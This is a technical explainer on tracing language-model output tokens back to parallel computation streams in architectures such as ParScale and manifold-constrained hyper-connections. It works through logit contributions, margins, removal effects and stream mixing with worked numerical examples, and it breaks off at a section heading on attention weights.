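# Attributing output tokens to parallel computation streams in language models

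## Language models that run several streams and merge them

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. Most models use a single chain of computation to get from the text so far to the next token. Some newer designs run two, four or eight computations, called parallel streams, for the same position in the text and merge them before producing the token. Stream attribution is the practice of tracing a piece of the output back to one of these streams.

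How output tokens can be attributed to streams depends heavily on how the model merges the streams. *Parallel Scaling Law for Language Models* (Chen, Hui and colleagues, 2025) introduced ParScale, which runs an entire model several times and takes a weighted average of the results at the end. The paper includes sample text in which a colour marks the stream with the largest weight for each token. *Hyper-Connections* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) presented a method that runs the model once but gives it several running vectors in place of one, and mixes them at every layer. Researchers call both these vectors and ParScale's parallel runs "streams".

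### One prediction from start to finish

The model splits the text "The capital of France is" into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and an embedding table turns each token into a long list of numbers, its hidden vector.

The hidden vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two sublayers. The attention sublayer lets a position draw on earlier positions. Every position produces a key and a value, two vectors derived from its hidden vector. The current position compares its query vector with each key and uses the results to weight an average of the corresponding values. The feed-forward sublayer transforms each position's vector separately.

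Neither sublayer replaces the hidden vector. Each adds its output to it. If $x_l$ is the vector that enters sublayer $l$, and $F_l$ is the sublayer's computation (including a normalisation of its input), then

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + F_l(x_l).$$

Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Applying the rule over and over, as Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) do in *mHC*, gives

$$x_L = x_1 + \sum_{i=1}^{L-1} F_i(x_i),$$

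so the vector at the top of the stack is literally a sum, with one term for the embedding and one for each sublayer. That makes it tempting to divide up the credit for a prediction term by term. The catch is in the argument of each $F_i$. Sublayer 30 computes its term from the total of everything that sublayers 1 to 29 added, so the term with the label 30 carries their work too.

At the last position, the model now has to turn a vector into a prediction. The final normalisation rescales the vector; the common version divides every entry by the root mean square of all the entries and multiplies it by a learned constant. The unembedding is a matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary, and the dot product of a row with the normalised vector is that token's logit, its raw score. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

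$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}.$$

If the vocabulary contained only "Paris", "Lyon" and "the", with logits of 5, 3 and 1, their probabilities would be 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. The model outputs one token, either the most likely one or one drawn at random according to these probabilities, then appends it to the text and repeats the process.

Because the unembedding is linear, unembedding two vectors and adding the logits gives the same result as adding the vectors first. This fails if the vectors are normalised before unembedding, because the normalisation's divisor depends on the whole vector. In a model with several streams, it therefore matters a good deal whether the streams are merged before or after the final normalisation. A paper's main equation may not show the order.

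### ParScale: the same model, P times over

ParScale grew out of classifier-free guidance, a technique from image generation. In that technique, a model runs once on the proper input and once on a degraded version, and the final output is moved away from the degraded result. Chen and colleagues suspected that the benefit came from the doubled computation. ParScale uses $P$ runs, and training, rather than a fixed rule, determines how they differ and how they combine.

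The model copies the input $P$ times and processes every copy with the same weights, so the streams would be identical unless something else differed between them. ParScale gives each stream its own prefix, a block of learned keys and values that sits in front of the real text in every attention layer. In the main configuration, the prefix is 48 positions long. When stream 2 processes the word "is", its attention averages over the values from "The capital of France" and from 48 artificial positions that no other stream has. Random starting values for the prefixes were enough to produce diverse outputs.

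How the streams are separated seems to matter little. Chen and colleagues also tried small learned adjustments to the weights, alone or on top of prefixes, and the results differed by around 0.1%. The number of streams matters more. In a 0.5-billion-parameter model they trained on Python code, the loss (average prediction error, where lower is better) fell from 1.1518 with one stream to 1.1276 with two, 1.1145 with four and 1.1019 with eight.

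Inside the stack the streams do not touch. Each keeps its own keys and values for the earlier text, and at the top $P$ separate vectors $y_1, \dots, y_P$ come out. A small network $h$ takes all of them, joined end to end, and produces $P$ numbers, which a softmax makes positive with a sum of one:

$$(w_1, \dots, w_P) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(h([y_1; \dots; y_P])\big).$$

These are the merge weights (the paper's term is "aggregation weights"), and the model computes them afresh for every token. Early in training the network tended to put nearly all the weight on a few streams, which left the other streams' prefixes with almost no learning signal. Chen and colleagues therefore smooth the weights:

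$$w_i \leftarrow (1-\epsilon)\, w_i + \frac{\epsilon}{P}, \qquad \epsilon = 0.1.$$

This keeps every weight between 0.0125 and 0.9125 with eight streams, and between 0.05 and 0.95 with two. Every stream therefore has some weight in the merge, not just the winning stream (the one with the largest weight). The weighted sum $\sum_i w_i y_i$ then passes towards the unembedding.

Where does the final normalisation sit? The paper's formula leaves this open, since it uses one symbol for the stacked layers as a whole. The released code is unambiguous: it applies the final normalisation to each of the $P$ vectors separately, feeds the normalised vectors to the weighting network, sums them, and passes the sum straight to the unembedding. The normalisation comes before the sum. With $y_i$ for the normalised vectors and $U$ for the unembedding matrix,

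$$z = U \sum_{i=1}^{P} w_i\, y_i = \sum_{i=1}^{P} w_i\, (U y_i).$$

Each merged logit is exactly the weighted average of the logits the streams would give on their own, which makes this architecture especially convenient for attribution.

In the theoretical part of the same paper, Chen and colleagues derive a scaling law by setting every weight to $1/P$ and averaging the streams' probabilities, whereas the code in effect averages their logits. The results can differ considerably. If there are only two candidate tokens, and one stream gives "Paris" 99% while the other gives it 30%, averaging the probabilities yields 64.5%. Averaging the logits and then applying the softmax yields about 87%, because the confident stream has a much larger gap between its two logits. Token attribution in the released models should therefore use logits.

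The streams are coupled through both the weighting network and the generated text. The weighting network takes all $P$ vectors as input, so a change in stream 5 can alter the weight on stream 3. Once the merged model outputs "Paris", every stream receives "Paris" as its next input, including streams that would have produced something else on their own.

The prefixes and the weighting network add only about 0.2% to the parameter count for each stream. Chen and colleagues fit a law in which running $P$ streams improves a model as much as multiplying its parameters by $k \ln P + 1$. They estimate $k$ at 0.39 for Python code and 0.33 for general text, so eight streams would match a model about 1.8 times as large on code and 1.7 times as large on general text.

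### Hyper-connections: one model, several residual streams

Hyper-connections keep several copies of the residual stream but run each layer's computation only once. Zhu and colleagues wanted to ease a trade-off in the ordinary design. Depending on where the normalisation sits, either the hidden vectors in deep layers become so similar that extra layers add little, or the training signal weakens before it reaches the early layers. Their method learns the strength of each connection during training.

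The model copies the embedding $n$ times (four is the usual number) and stacks the copies as the rows of a matrix $X$. Each sublayer then performs the update

$$X_{l+1} = H_l^{\mathrm{res}} X_l + (H_l^{\mathrm{post}})^{\top} F_l\big(H_l^{\mathrm{pre}} X_l\big).$$

*How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the clearest names for the three maps. The read map $H^{\mathrm{pre}}$ has $n$ numbers and combines the streams into one vector of ordinary width, which the sublayer processes. The write map $H^{\mathrm{post}}$ also has $n$ numbers and adds a scaled copy of the sublayer's output to each stream. The residual mixer $H^{\mathrm{res}}$ is an $n \times n$ matrix that blends the streams on the skip path, the route around the sublayer.

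For example, suppose two streams each hold a single number, 4 and 2. A read map of (0.75, 0.25) combines these into a sublayer input of 3.5. If the sublayer outputs 1, a write map of (1, 0.5) turns that into additions of 1 and 0.5. A mixer that keeps 90% of each stream and takes 10% from the other turns the original 4 and 2 into 3.8 and 2.2. Adding the write map's results gives new stream values of 4.8 and 2.7.

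In the dynamic version, which is the one in general use, the model computes part of each of the three maps for each token from the current contents of the streams and adds it to a learned constant part. Zhu and colleagues start training from settings that reproduce an ordinary model: successive layers read the streams in rotation, every layer writes equally to all of them, and the mixer is the identity matrix, which leaves each stream unchanged. The streams are identical at that point, so any differences between them in a finished model come from training.

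With hyper-connections, each sublayer still performs only one computation. It receives a single mixture of the streams and returns scaled copies of a single output vector, which Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat as the design's main limitation in *GHC*. This also limits attribution, because a hyper-connection stream computes nothing by itself and is closer to storage that all the sublayers share, whereas a ParScale stream runs independently from input to output.

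### The constraint that makes it mHC

Mixers multiply as the network gets deeper, and a product of unconstrained matrices can blow up. In a model of 27 billion parameters, Xie and colleagues, who work at the Chinese company DeepSeek, measured signal gains peaking near 3,000 and saw the loss jump at around 12,000 training steps. Their fix, manifold-constrained hyper-connections or mHC, is to require

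$$H^{\mathrm{res}} \ge 0, \qquad H^{\mathrm{res}} \mathbf{1} = \mathbf{1}, \qquad \mathbf{1}^{\top} H^{\mathrm{res}} = \mathbf{1}^{\top},$$

that is, non-negative entries, rows that sum to one and columns that sum to one. Because of the rows, each new stream is a weighted average of the old ones. Because of the columns, mixing moves content between streams without changing their total. A product of such matrices has the same properties, so depth no longer does damage. Xie and colleagues also keep the other two maps positive, with read weights between 0 and 1 and write weights between 0 and 2. Neither set has to sum to one. (The original hyper-connections allow negative values, which makes "the largest weight" a shakier idea to begin with.)

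In practice the constraint holds only approximately. The model rescales columns and rows in alternation, 20 times. Because it rescales the rows last, the row sums are correct and any remaining error is in the columns. Xie and colleagues report that the gain of the composed mixers stays below about 1.6. But in the experiments in *mHC-lite* (Yang and Gao, 2026), the column sums of a single mixer differed from one by up to 100%, and those of the product across a 24-layer network by up to 220%. Yang and Gao instead build the mixer as a weighted average of permutation matrices, which satisfies the constraint exactly.

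Other developers have dropped the mixing. Li and colleagues describe a variant that replaces the mixer with the identity matrix. They report that it performs about as well as mHC with less overhead, and several recent models have adopted it. In this variant, content can move between streams only through a sublayer. Their own design, grouped hyper-connections, goes further by splitting each sublayer into groups of attention heads or feed-forward channels, with separate read and write weights for each group. Such a sublayer therefore has no single read or write weight per stream to report.

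At the top of the stack the streams have to become one vector again. Zhu and colleagues add them up, apply the final normalisation and then the unembedding:

$$z = U\, \mathrm{norm}\Big(\sum_{s=1}^{n} x_s\Big).$$

This order is the reverse of ParScale's. The divisor in the normalisation depends on all the streams together, so the streams don't have separate logits that average to the model's. The mHC constraint applies only to the mixer. A developer could still replace the plain sum in the final step with a learned weighted one, so an analyst has to check the code of the model at hand.

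The plain sum has a consequence that is worth working out. Let $S_l$ be the sum of all the streams at sublayer $l$. If the mixer's columns sum to exactly one, adding up the rows of the update equation gives

$$S_{l+1} = S_l + \Big(\sum_{j=1}^{n} h_{l,j}^{\mathrm{post}}\Big) F_l\big(H_l^{\mathrm{pre}} X_l\big),$$

where $h_{l,j}^{\mathrm{post}}$ is the write weight for stream $j$. The mixer has vanished from the equation. It affects the prediction only through what later sublayers read. The same goes for the division of a sublayer's output among the streams, and after the last sublayer nothing reads them any more. So in that sublayer it makes no difference to the token whether the output lands mostly in stream 0 or mostly in stream 3. A map that coloured tokens by the largest write weight at the top of such a model would be colouring something with no effect at all.

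Most of the detailed evidence on trained mHC models concerns two of them. Zhao and colleagues study DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 43 layers, four streams and 284 billion parameters, of which about 13 billion are active for each token. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) trained and released the other, a model with 781 million parameters, for *Ablate and Rescue*.

### Mixture-of-experts layers

The gap between 284 billion parameters and 13 billion active ones comes from mixture-of-experts layers, which use a different kind of parallelism. Each of these layers replaces the single feed-forward network with many alternative ones, called experts, and adds a small router that scores every expert for the current token. Only the top few run, such as 8 out of 256 in an example from Li and colleagues. The layer multiplies their outputs by routing weights and adds them together to produce the sublayer's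 single output. Unlike a ParScale stream, an expert covers only one sublayer and doesn't produce a prediction, and most experts sit idle for any given token. As with streams, readers may be tempted to label a token by the expert with the largest routing weight. DeepSeek-V4-Flash combines experts inside the feed-forward sublayers with four mHC streams that run around those sublayers.

### What the place of the merge allows

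ParScale merges its streams once for each token, at the end. It uses $P$ weights, one for each stream, and each weight multiplies the vector produced by that stream's complete computation. The statement "this token came from stream 3" therefore has a definite meaning, though it may still mislead.

Hyper-connections merge streams throughout the network. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 86 sublayers, each with four read weights, four write weights and a four-by-four mixer, all of which can vary with the token. One sublayer may read mainly from stream 0 and write mainly to stream 2, where a later sublayer reads the result. By the time the streams are combined into one vector, the content of stream 2 has passed through computations that drew on all four streams. An analyst can identify which stream dominated a particular read or write, but assigning the whole token to one stream requires a rule for reducing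 the 86 sublayers to a single label, which the architecture does not provide.

Mixture-of-experts models merge their experts' outputs within each mixture-of-experts layer, so a token has a separate set of chosen experts in every such layer. A claim about an expert therefore has to include the layer, because expert 17 in layer 5 and expert 17 in layer 6 are different networks.

### Three questions about one token

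Even when the streams merge only once, at the end, "which stream did this token come from?" can mean several things. Suppose a ParScale model with two streams is choosing between "Paris" and "Lyon". Stream 1 has a merge weight of 0.6 and gives the two tokens logits of 2 and 1. Stream 2 has a weight of 0.4 and gives them logits of 6 and 1. The merged logits are 3.6 for "Paris" and 1.0 for "Lyon", so the model gives "Paris" a probability of 93%.

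Stream 1 had the largest weight, by 0.6 to 0.4, so a map that colours each word by its highest-weighted stream would give this word stream 1's colour. However, the weight gives no information about what it multiplies.

Stream 1 contributed 1.2 to the logit of 3.6 for "Paris", and stream 2 contributed 2.4. Measured by logit contribution, the token belongs to stream 2.

If stream 2 is deleted and stream 1 gets the full weight, "Paris" still comes first, at 73%. If stream 1 is deleted instead, "Paris" rises to 99%. Either stream alone would have produced "Paris", but the model's confidence depended on both. Only an intervention of this sort measures the effect of removing a stream. Peng and colleagues removed and restored streams in their own model because they did not think that similarity or attribution scores alone could reveal a stream's importance. Zhao and colleagues likewise hold that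 uneven weights do not by themselves make the lightly weighted streams dispensable. The experimenter must also choose what to put in the missing stream's place. If stream 1 had kept its old weight of 0.6 after stream 2 was deleted, the probability of "Paris" would have been 65% instead of 73%.

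## What the mathematics allows: weight, logit contribution and removal effect

A merged logit in ParScale is the weighted average of the streams' own logits, so it divides exactly into one term per stream. Let $u_v$ be the row of the unembedding matrix for token $v$, and $y_i$ the normalised vector from stream $i$. Then

$$z_v = \sum_{i=1}^{P} c_i(v), \qquad c_i(v) = w_i\,(u_v \cdot y_i).$$

The term $c_i(v)$ is stream $i$'s logit contribution to token $v$. The contributions sum exactly to the logit because the output layer in the released code, Hugging Face's *modeling qwen2 parscale*, has no bias term. If it had one, part of the logit would come from no stream.

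The algebra needs one more step when a model normalises after the merge. *mHC-SSM* (2026) describes such a model, a state-space model (one that carries a running state through the text in place of attention) with several residual streams. At the top it takes a weighted sum of the streams, then normalises, then applies the output layer. Write $h_i$ for the streams before normalisation, $m = \sum_i w_i h_i$ for the merged vector, $g$ for the normalisation's learned constants and $r$ for its divisor, the root mean square of $m$. The logit is

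$$z_v = \frac{u_v \cdot (g \odot m)}{r(m)},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Because $r$ depends on all the streams at once, the standard approach is to run the model, record the value of $r$ and treat it as a constant, which gives $c_i(v) = w_i\, u_v \cdot (g \odot h_i)/r$. These terms still add up exactly to the logit, because $r$ is the number the model really used.

Holding $r$ fixed does not affect any statement about shares, because every stream and every token has the same divisor, which cancels out. It does introduce error when predicting the effect of removing a stream. If stream 2 were removed, $r$ would change, and so would stream 1's term.

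(The merge weights in *mHC-SSM* also carry no dependence on the token. A map that coloured each token by the largest of them would be one colour from beginning to end.)

### When the winning stream contributes almost nothing

Consider, as an example, a model with two streams and a vocabulary of two tokens, A and B, ignoring normalisation. Stream 1 has a merge weight of 0.7 and stream 2 a weight of 0.3.

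| | Weight | Own logits (A, B) | Contribution to A | Contribution to B | Contribution to A's margin over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stream 1 | 0.7 | 1.0, 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| Stream 2 | 0.3 | 4.0, −1.0 | 1.20 | −0.30 | 1.50 |
| Merged | 1.0 | | 1.90 | 0.26 | 1.64 |

The model gives A a probability of 83.8%. Stream 1 has more than twice the weight of stream 2, so a map coloured by weight would show A in stream 1's colour. But stream 2 contributes 1.50 of the 1.64 by which A's logit exceeds B's, or 91%. Stream 1's large weight multiplies a gap of only 0.2 between its two logits, while stream 2's small weight multiplies a gap of 5.

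The winning stream can even give a higher logit to the other token. If stream 1's logits were 0.8 for A and 1.0 for B, its contribution to the margin would be −0.14. A would still be the more likely token, at 79.6%, and would be shown in stream 1's colour, even though stream 1 on its own would have produced B. Stream 2 would then supply 110% of the margin. Signed amounts are easier to read than such percentages, especially when the margin is small.

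The smoothing Chen and colleagues apply in ParScale limits how unequal the weights can be. With two streams, the heavier weight is at most 19 times the lighter one, so a gap 19 times as wide is always enough for the lighter stream to match the heavier one. With eight streams, the maximum ratio is 73.

Logit contributions leave out a ParScale stream's influence on the other streams' weights. In the example, moving 0.05 of weight from stream 1 to stream 2 raises the margin from 1.64 to 1.88, and this increase of 0.24 is larger than stream 1's entire direct contribution. If something in stream 1's vector causes the shift, the logit split still attributes the increase to stream 2.

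### Margins instead of raw logits

From the table, stream 1's share of A can be calculated as 37% (0.70 out of 1.90) or 9% (0.14 out of 1.64). The margin is the better basis because softmax depends only on differences between logits.

If stream 1's logits were 11.0 and 10.8 instead of 1.0 and 0.8, its probabilities would not change. The merged model's probabilities would not change either, because both merged logits would rise by 7. Stream 1's share of A's raw logit would rise from 37% to 87%, but its contribution to the margin would stay at 0.14.

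A real model has this ambiguity too. Adding the same vector $a$ to every row of the unembedding matrix shifts stream $i$'s contribution to every logit by $a \cdot y_i$. The shift is the same for all tokens, so no prediction changes, but it differs from stream to stream. The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't determine $a$. A stream's share of a raw logit therefore depends partly on which of these equivalent matrices training happened to produce.

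Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, deal with this by subtracting the average unembedding row before measuring contributions. They work on ordinary transformers and split the logit among attention heads and feed-forward layers, with the normalisation's divisor fixed as above. The subtraction compares the chosen token with the average of the whole vocabulary. If A and B are the only tokens, the result is half the margin, so stream 2's share is again 91%. In a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, most of which would be absurd in the context, the average is very different from the runner-up. A stream that separates plausible words from implausible ones gets a large contribution when measured against the average, even if it doesn't help choose between the last two candidates.

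A claim about which stream put a token ahead therefore has to name the rival token. Suppose there is a third token, C, to which stream 1 gives a logit of −3.0 and stream 2 a logit of 3.9. The merged logit for C is −0.93, so A leads it by 2.83, and stream 1 supplies 2.80 of that lead. Stream 1 put A ahead of C, but stream 2 put A ahead of B, so neither stream is *the* source of A.

### Why the split stops at the softmax

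Most readers would rather hear about probabilities than logits. With two tokens the nearest exact statement concerns odds, and it is a product:

$$\frac{p(A)}{p(B)} = e^{0.14} \times e^{1.50} = 1.15 \times 4.48 = 5.16.$$

Stream 1 multiplies the odds of A by 1.15 and stream 2 multiplies them by 4.48. The change in A's probability does not divide as cleanly between the streams. With no contributions, A and B have 50% each. Adding stream 1's contribution first raises A by 3.5 percentage points, and adding stream 2's then raises it by another 30.3. In the opposite order, stream 2 adds 31.8 points and stream 1 adds only 2.0. The total is 33.8 points either way, but each stream's share depends on the order because the curve from margin to probability flattens as the probability nears 100%.

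The difference is modest here but can be much larger. If two streams each contributed 4 to the margin, the first would get 48 points and the second less than 2.

A model that merged probabilities instead of logits would not have this problem. In the example, stream 1 alone gives A 55.0% and stream 2 alone gives it 99.3%, so

$$p(A) = 0.7 \times 0.550 + 0.3 \times 0.993 = 0.385 + 0.298 = 0.683.$$

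Stream 1's share of the credit for A is now $0.385/0.683$, or about 56%. This share can be read literally as a probability. If the model picked one stream at random, with the merge weights as the odds, and then drew the token from that stream alone, the output probabilities would be exactly the same. Given that the token was A, the chance that it came from stream 1 would be 56%. If the token were B, the chance would be above 99%.

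Even so, 56% overstates stream 1's contribution, because the 55% probability it gives A is barely above the 50% expected by chance. If we count only what each stream adds above 50%, stream 1 contributes 0.035 of 0.183, or 19%. Splitting a probability additively therefore still requires choosing a baseline.

A probability split still doesn't work for the released ParScale models because they average logits. In the example, averaging logits gives A a probability of 83.8% instead of 68.3%.

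### IG-Lens: an exact split for layers

For layers, Nguyen (2026), in *IG-Lens*, found a split that does add up in probability. The starting point is an older tool, the logit lens, which takes the hidden vector at some intermediate layer and applies the final normalisation and unembedding to it, as if the model had stopped there. Call the resulting probability of the chosen token $f(h)$. Nguyen picks a set of layers $L_1 < \dots < L_k$ that ends with the last one, and a baseline vector $h_{L_0}$ averaged from the text. The credit for each chosen layer is an integral of the gradient of $f$ along the straight line from the previous chosen hidden vector to this one:

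$$\mathrm{IG}_{L_j} = \int_0^1 \nabla f\big(h_{L_{j-1}} + a\,\Delta_j\big)\cdot \Delta_j \, da, \qquad \Delta_j = h_{L_j} - h_{L_{j-1}}.$$

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the integral of a gradient along a path equals the difference between the values at its ends, so $\mathrm{IG}_{L_j} = f(h_{L_j}) - f(h_{L_{j-1}})$. Summed over the chosen layers, everything in the middle cancels:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathrm{IG}_{L_j} = f(h_{\text{final}}) - f(h_{\text{baseline}}).$$

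The softmax and the normalisation are both inside $f$, so the method doesn't need to hold anything fixed. Although each layer's credit is written as an integral, it is simply the change in the logit-lens reading since the last chosen layer. The default version of the method computes this by subtraction, without gradients. Nguyen accepts that the telescoping step is elementary and claims the additive split of probability as the contribution.

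In one example, Nguyen used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model, with layers 12 to 16 as the stops. For the token "capital" in "The capital of Vietnam is Hanoi", layer 12 receives 0.959, layer 13 receives 0.033, layer 14 receives −0.081 and layer 15 receives 0.080. The negative value shows that the reading got worse at layer 14 before recovering. Layer 12 was the earliest stop, so its 0.959 includes the credit for everything below it. Its credit could be quite different if layer 6 were also a stop.

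The method also leaves out a hidden vector's effect on later layers. If layer 12 writes something that the unembedding cannot yet read and layer 15 turns it into the answer, the method credits layer 15. Nguyen acknowledges this limitation and refers readers who want a layer's total effect to other tools. The paper also proposes a test against ablation, in which deleting the layer where a token's probability supposedly forms should hurt more than deleting another. It reports no results for this test, and the checks it does report establish that the sums are correct.

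Nguyen doesn't extend the idea to parallel streams, which, unlike layers, have no order. If one imposes an order, stream 1 gets 3.5 or 2.0 points depending on the order chosen. One remedy is to average over all possible orders, which game theorists call the Shapley value. In the running example, this gives stream 1 about 2.7 points and stream 2 about 31.0. Another is to scale up all the contributions together along a straight line from zero, which gives 2.9 and 30.9. Both methods add up to the full 33.8 points. With only two tokens, the straight-line method reproduces the margin shares exactly, so it changes the units but not the ranking. With a larger vocabulary, that equivalence no longer holds, and the analyst has to defend the choice of path as well as the choice of baseline.

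### Deleting a stream

In the running example, the choice of what to do with a deleted stream's weight changes the result considerably.

| Deleted | Margin and probability of A if the other weight stays as it is | Margin and probability of A if the other weight rises to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.64, 83.8% | 1.64, 83.8% |
| Stream 1 | 1.50, 81.8% | 5.00, 99.3% |
| Stream 2 | 0.14, 53.5% | 0.20, 55.0% |

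The two procedures give opposite signs for stream 1. Deleting the stream without rescaling makes A slightly less likely, so the stream seems to have raised A's probability. Deleting it with rescaling makes A far more likely, so it seems to have lowered A's probability.

A little algebra shows that these are answers to separate questions. Let $d_i$ be the gap between A and B in stream $i$'s own logits, and $D = \sum_i w_i d_i$ the merged margin. Then deleting stream $i$ lowers the margin by

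$$w_i d_i \quad \text{(other weights unchanged)}, \qquad \frac{w_i}{1-w_i}\,(d_i - D) \quad \text{(other weights rescaled)}.$$

The first expression is the logit contribution, so in a ParScale model, deleting a stream at the merge with all other weights fixed gives no information about the margin beyond what the split already gave. The second expression measures the stream's disagreement with the merged model. It is positive if the stream favours A more strongly than the merged model does, negative if less strongly, and zero if the two margins are equal, however large the stream's weight.

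Leaving the weights unchanged also flattens the probabilities. Removing a stream with weight 0.7 leaves only the other stream's logits multiplied by 0.3, which has the same effect as a sampling temperature of 3.3. Part of the measured damage then comes from this flattening rather than from losing the deleted stream's information. A third option is to have the weighting network recompute the weights with a blank or average vector in place of the missing stream. This includes the stream's indirect effect through the weights, but it gives the network an input unlike those it was trained on.

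If a model normalises after the merge, both procedures in the table give the same prediction, because multiplying the whole merged vector by a positive constant doesn't change the normalised result (apart from the effect of a tiny constant that implementations add to the divisor). But in these models the deletion effect doesn't equal the logit contribution, because the contribution is calculated with a fixed divisor.

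Contribution and removal effect differ most clearly when the streams are identical. Suppose both streams in the example give logits of 4.0 and −1.0. The merged margin is 5, with contributions of 3.5 from stream 1 and 1.5 from stream 2. Deleting either stream and rescaling leaves the margin at 5, so both removal effects are zero, even though at least one stream is necessary to produce the output. The weights are also uninformative here, because 0.7 and 0.3 give the same output as 0.1 and 0.9. The stream with the larger weight could change from token to token without affecting the output.

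Real ParScale streams are not identical, but they may be more alike than a colourful map suggests. In the pilot experiments with two streams, Chen and colleagues also trained a version that takes a plain average, so the streams tie in weight on every token. Its loss was only 0.0012 higher than with learned weights, which means equal weights gave about 95% of the gain over a single stream. The comparison covers one small model trained on code, and an average over all tokens could hide some for which the weights matter a great deal. It also doesn't show that a model trained with learned weights would still perform well if someone made those weights equal after training.

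The scaling fits also suggest that the streams make similar errors. In the ParScale theory, a constant $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors of different streams, with 1 meaning that extra streams add nothing. Fitting it to the training runs gave 0.89 for Python code and 0.90 for general text. This evidence is indirect because it comes from the loss curves and a simplified model with equal weights, not from comparing the streams' predictions. If the errors are that similar, removing a stream should often have little effect, even when its weight is large.

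Chen, Plaat and van Stein tested how well contribution-style scores predict the effect of removing a component from an ordinary single-stream model. They scored each component by how strongly its output fed the attention heads and feed-forward layers above it, then subtracted that output from the inputs to those heads and layers and measured how much worse the model predicted text. On average, the scores agreed well with the damage. Within a layer, the rank correlation between the two ranged from 0.72 to 0.96 in models of 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

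A component can receive high credit without responding to the task. One test ran GPT-2 small on prompts such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", where the right answer is the name that appears once, and on matched prompts without the repeated name. Components in the lowest layer received high credit on both kinds of prompt, like a constant bias. The components that earlier intervention studies had tied to the task lost much of their credit on the matched prompts; in layers 2 to 6 they appeared 30 to 70 percentage points less often among the traced inputs. The same comparison would make sense for parallel streams, because a stream that adds 1.5 to A's margin on every prompt contributes to A without responding to anything in the prompt.

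### Following content through hyper-connections

In a model with hyper-connections there is no single merge to take apart. As Peng and colleagues observe, most interpretability techniques assume one residual stream and don't transfer directly to several. The final state does still expand into a sum. Applying the update rule repeatedly, as Xie and colleagues do, gives

$$X_L = M_0 X_1 + \sum_{i=1}^{L-1} M_i\,(H_i^{\mathrm{post}})^{\top} F_i\big(H_i^{\mathrm{pre}} X_i\big), \qquad M_i = H_{L-1}^{\mathrm{res}} \cdots H_{i+1}^{\mathrm{res}}.$$

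Each sublayer's output enters the streams through its write map, and every later residual mixer acts on it in turn. The matrix $M_i$ is the product of those mixers. Its entry in row $s$ and column $j$ is the fraction of what sublayer $i$ wrote to stream $j$ that ends up in stream $s$ at the top of the network.

So the final streams all contain the same outputs $F_i$ in different proportions. With the final divisor fixed, each final stream has a logit contribution, and these contributions add up to the logit. But a contribution of 1.5 from stream 2 means only that the relevant content was in stream 2 at the end. Attention in layer 5 may have computed that content and written most of it to stream 0.

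The mixers determine whether the stream where content is written is related to the stream where it arrives. The table covers a case with two streams, where each mixer keeps a fixed fraction of each stream and takes the rest from the other. It gives the share of a piece of content still in its original stream after 10 mixers and after 86, the number of sublayers in DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| Each mixer keeps | After 10 mixers | After 86 mixers |
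|---|---|---|
| 90% | 55.4% | 50.0% |
| 99% | 90.9% | 58.8% |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 92.1% |

At 50%, the content is spread evenly and its origin can't be recovered. The mixer in the middle row, which keeps 99%, looks like the identity matrix in any plot of a single layer, but across the whole network it destroys most of the information about where early content started. Any claim that streams keep their identity must therefore be based on the product of the mixers.

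Xie and colleagues point out that repeated multiplication by matrices of this kind tends to increase mixing. *cmHC* (2026), by researchers from China Telecom, Huawei and two universities, puts a bound on this process. It uses a number $\tau$ between 0 and 1 to measure how much the rows of a mixer differ. When $\tau$ is 0, all rows are the same, so every output stream is the same blend. For the two-stream mixers in the table, $\tau$ is twice the kept fraction minus one, and the values multiply from layer to layer. The researchers then forced some blending by keeping every entry of a four-stream mixer between 0.01 and 0.97, and this small restriction cut $\tau$ for the whole network by about 0.5. When they lowered the upper limit to 0.7, $\tau$ fell almost to zero and the product of the mixers was nearly uniform.

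Strong mixing erases the record of which stream older content came from, but it need not make the streams identical. Each sublayer writes to the streams in unequal amounts, which creates new differences that the bound on $\tau$ does not cover. In a heavily mixed model, the streams would mainly differ in what the last few sublayers wrote. *cmHC* does report that the streams differed less under forced blending, and it recommends forced blending only in the early layers.

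When the mixers are close to the identity, each stream is nearly a separate running total, so "written to stream 2" and "found in stream 2" mean almost the same thing. Trained mixers tend to be close to the identity, according to measurements in *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026). Even then, the streams' contents are not independent, because every sublayer reads a blend of them.

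### Stream numbers are arbitrary

Nothing in the architecture makes stream 0 different from stream 3 before training. In ParScale, swapping two prefixes, along with the matching inputs and outputs of the weighting network, renumbers the streams without changing the model's behavior. Eight streams can be numbered in 40,320 equivalent ways. Within one trained model, stream 3 always refers to the same prefix, but a finding such as "stream 3 handles punctuation" can't carry over to a second training run without an independent way of matching the streams.

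With hyper-connections, a stream's label isn't guaranteed to refer to the same content from one layer to the next. A mixer may be close to a permutation matrix, which reorders whole streams without blending them. Training doesn't seem to discourage this. *cmHC* changed the starting values in mHC-lite, the variant that builds mixers from permutation matrices, so that the mixers began near a permutation other than the identity. After 10,000 training steps, the average mixer was still close to that permutation. In such a model, the content of stream 0 at layer 10 may be in stream 2 at layer 11, so an analyst who follows stream 0 by its number would be following different content at each layer.

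Unconstrained hyper-connections allow still more freedom, at least in the static version, where the maps don't depend on the token. In the earlier example, two streams hold 4 and 2. If each is replaced by 1.5 times itself minus half the other, they hold 5 and 1. The sum is still 6, and the read maps, write maps and mixers can all absorb the change, so every sublayer receives the same input and the model makes the same predictions. But the first stream's share of the total has risen from 67% to 83%. In the unconstrained design, a stream's share of the final vector therefore partly reflects the coordinates that training happened to produce. The sign constraints in mHC narrow this freedom considerably.

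### The older dispute about attention weights

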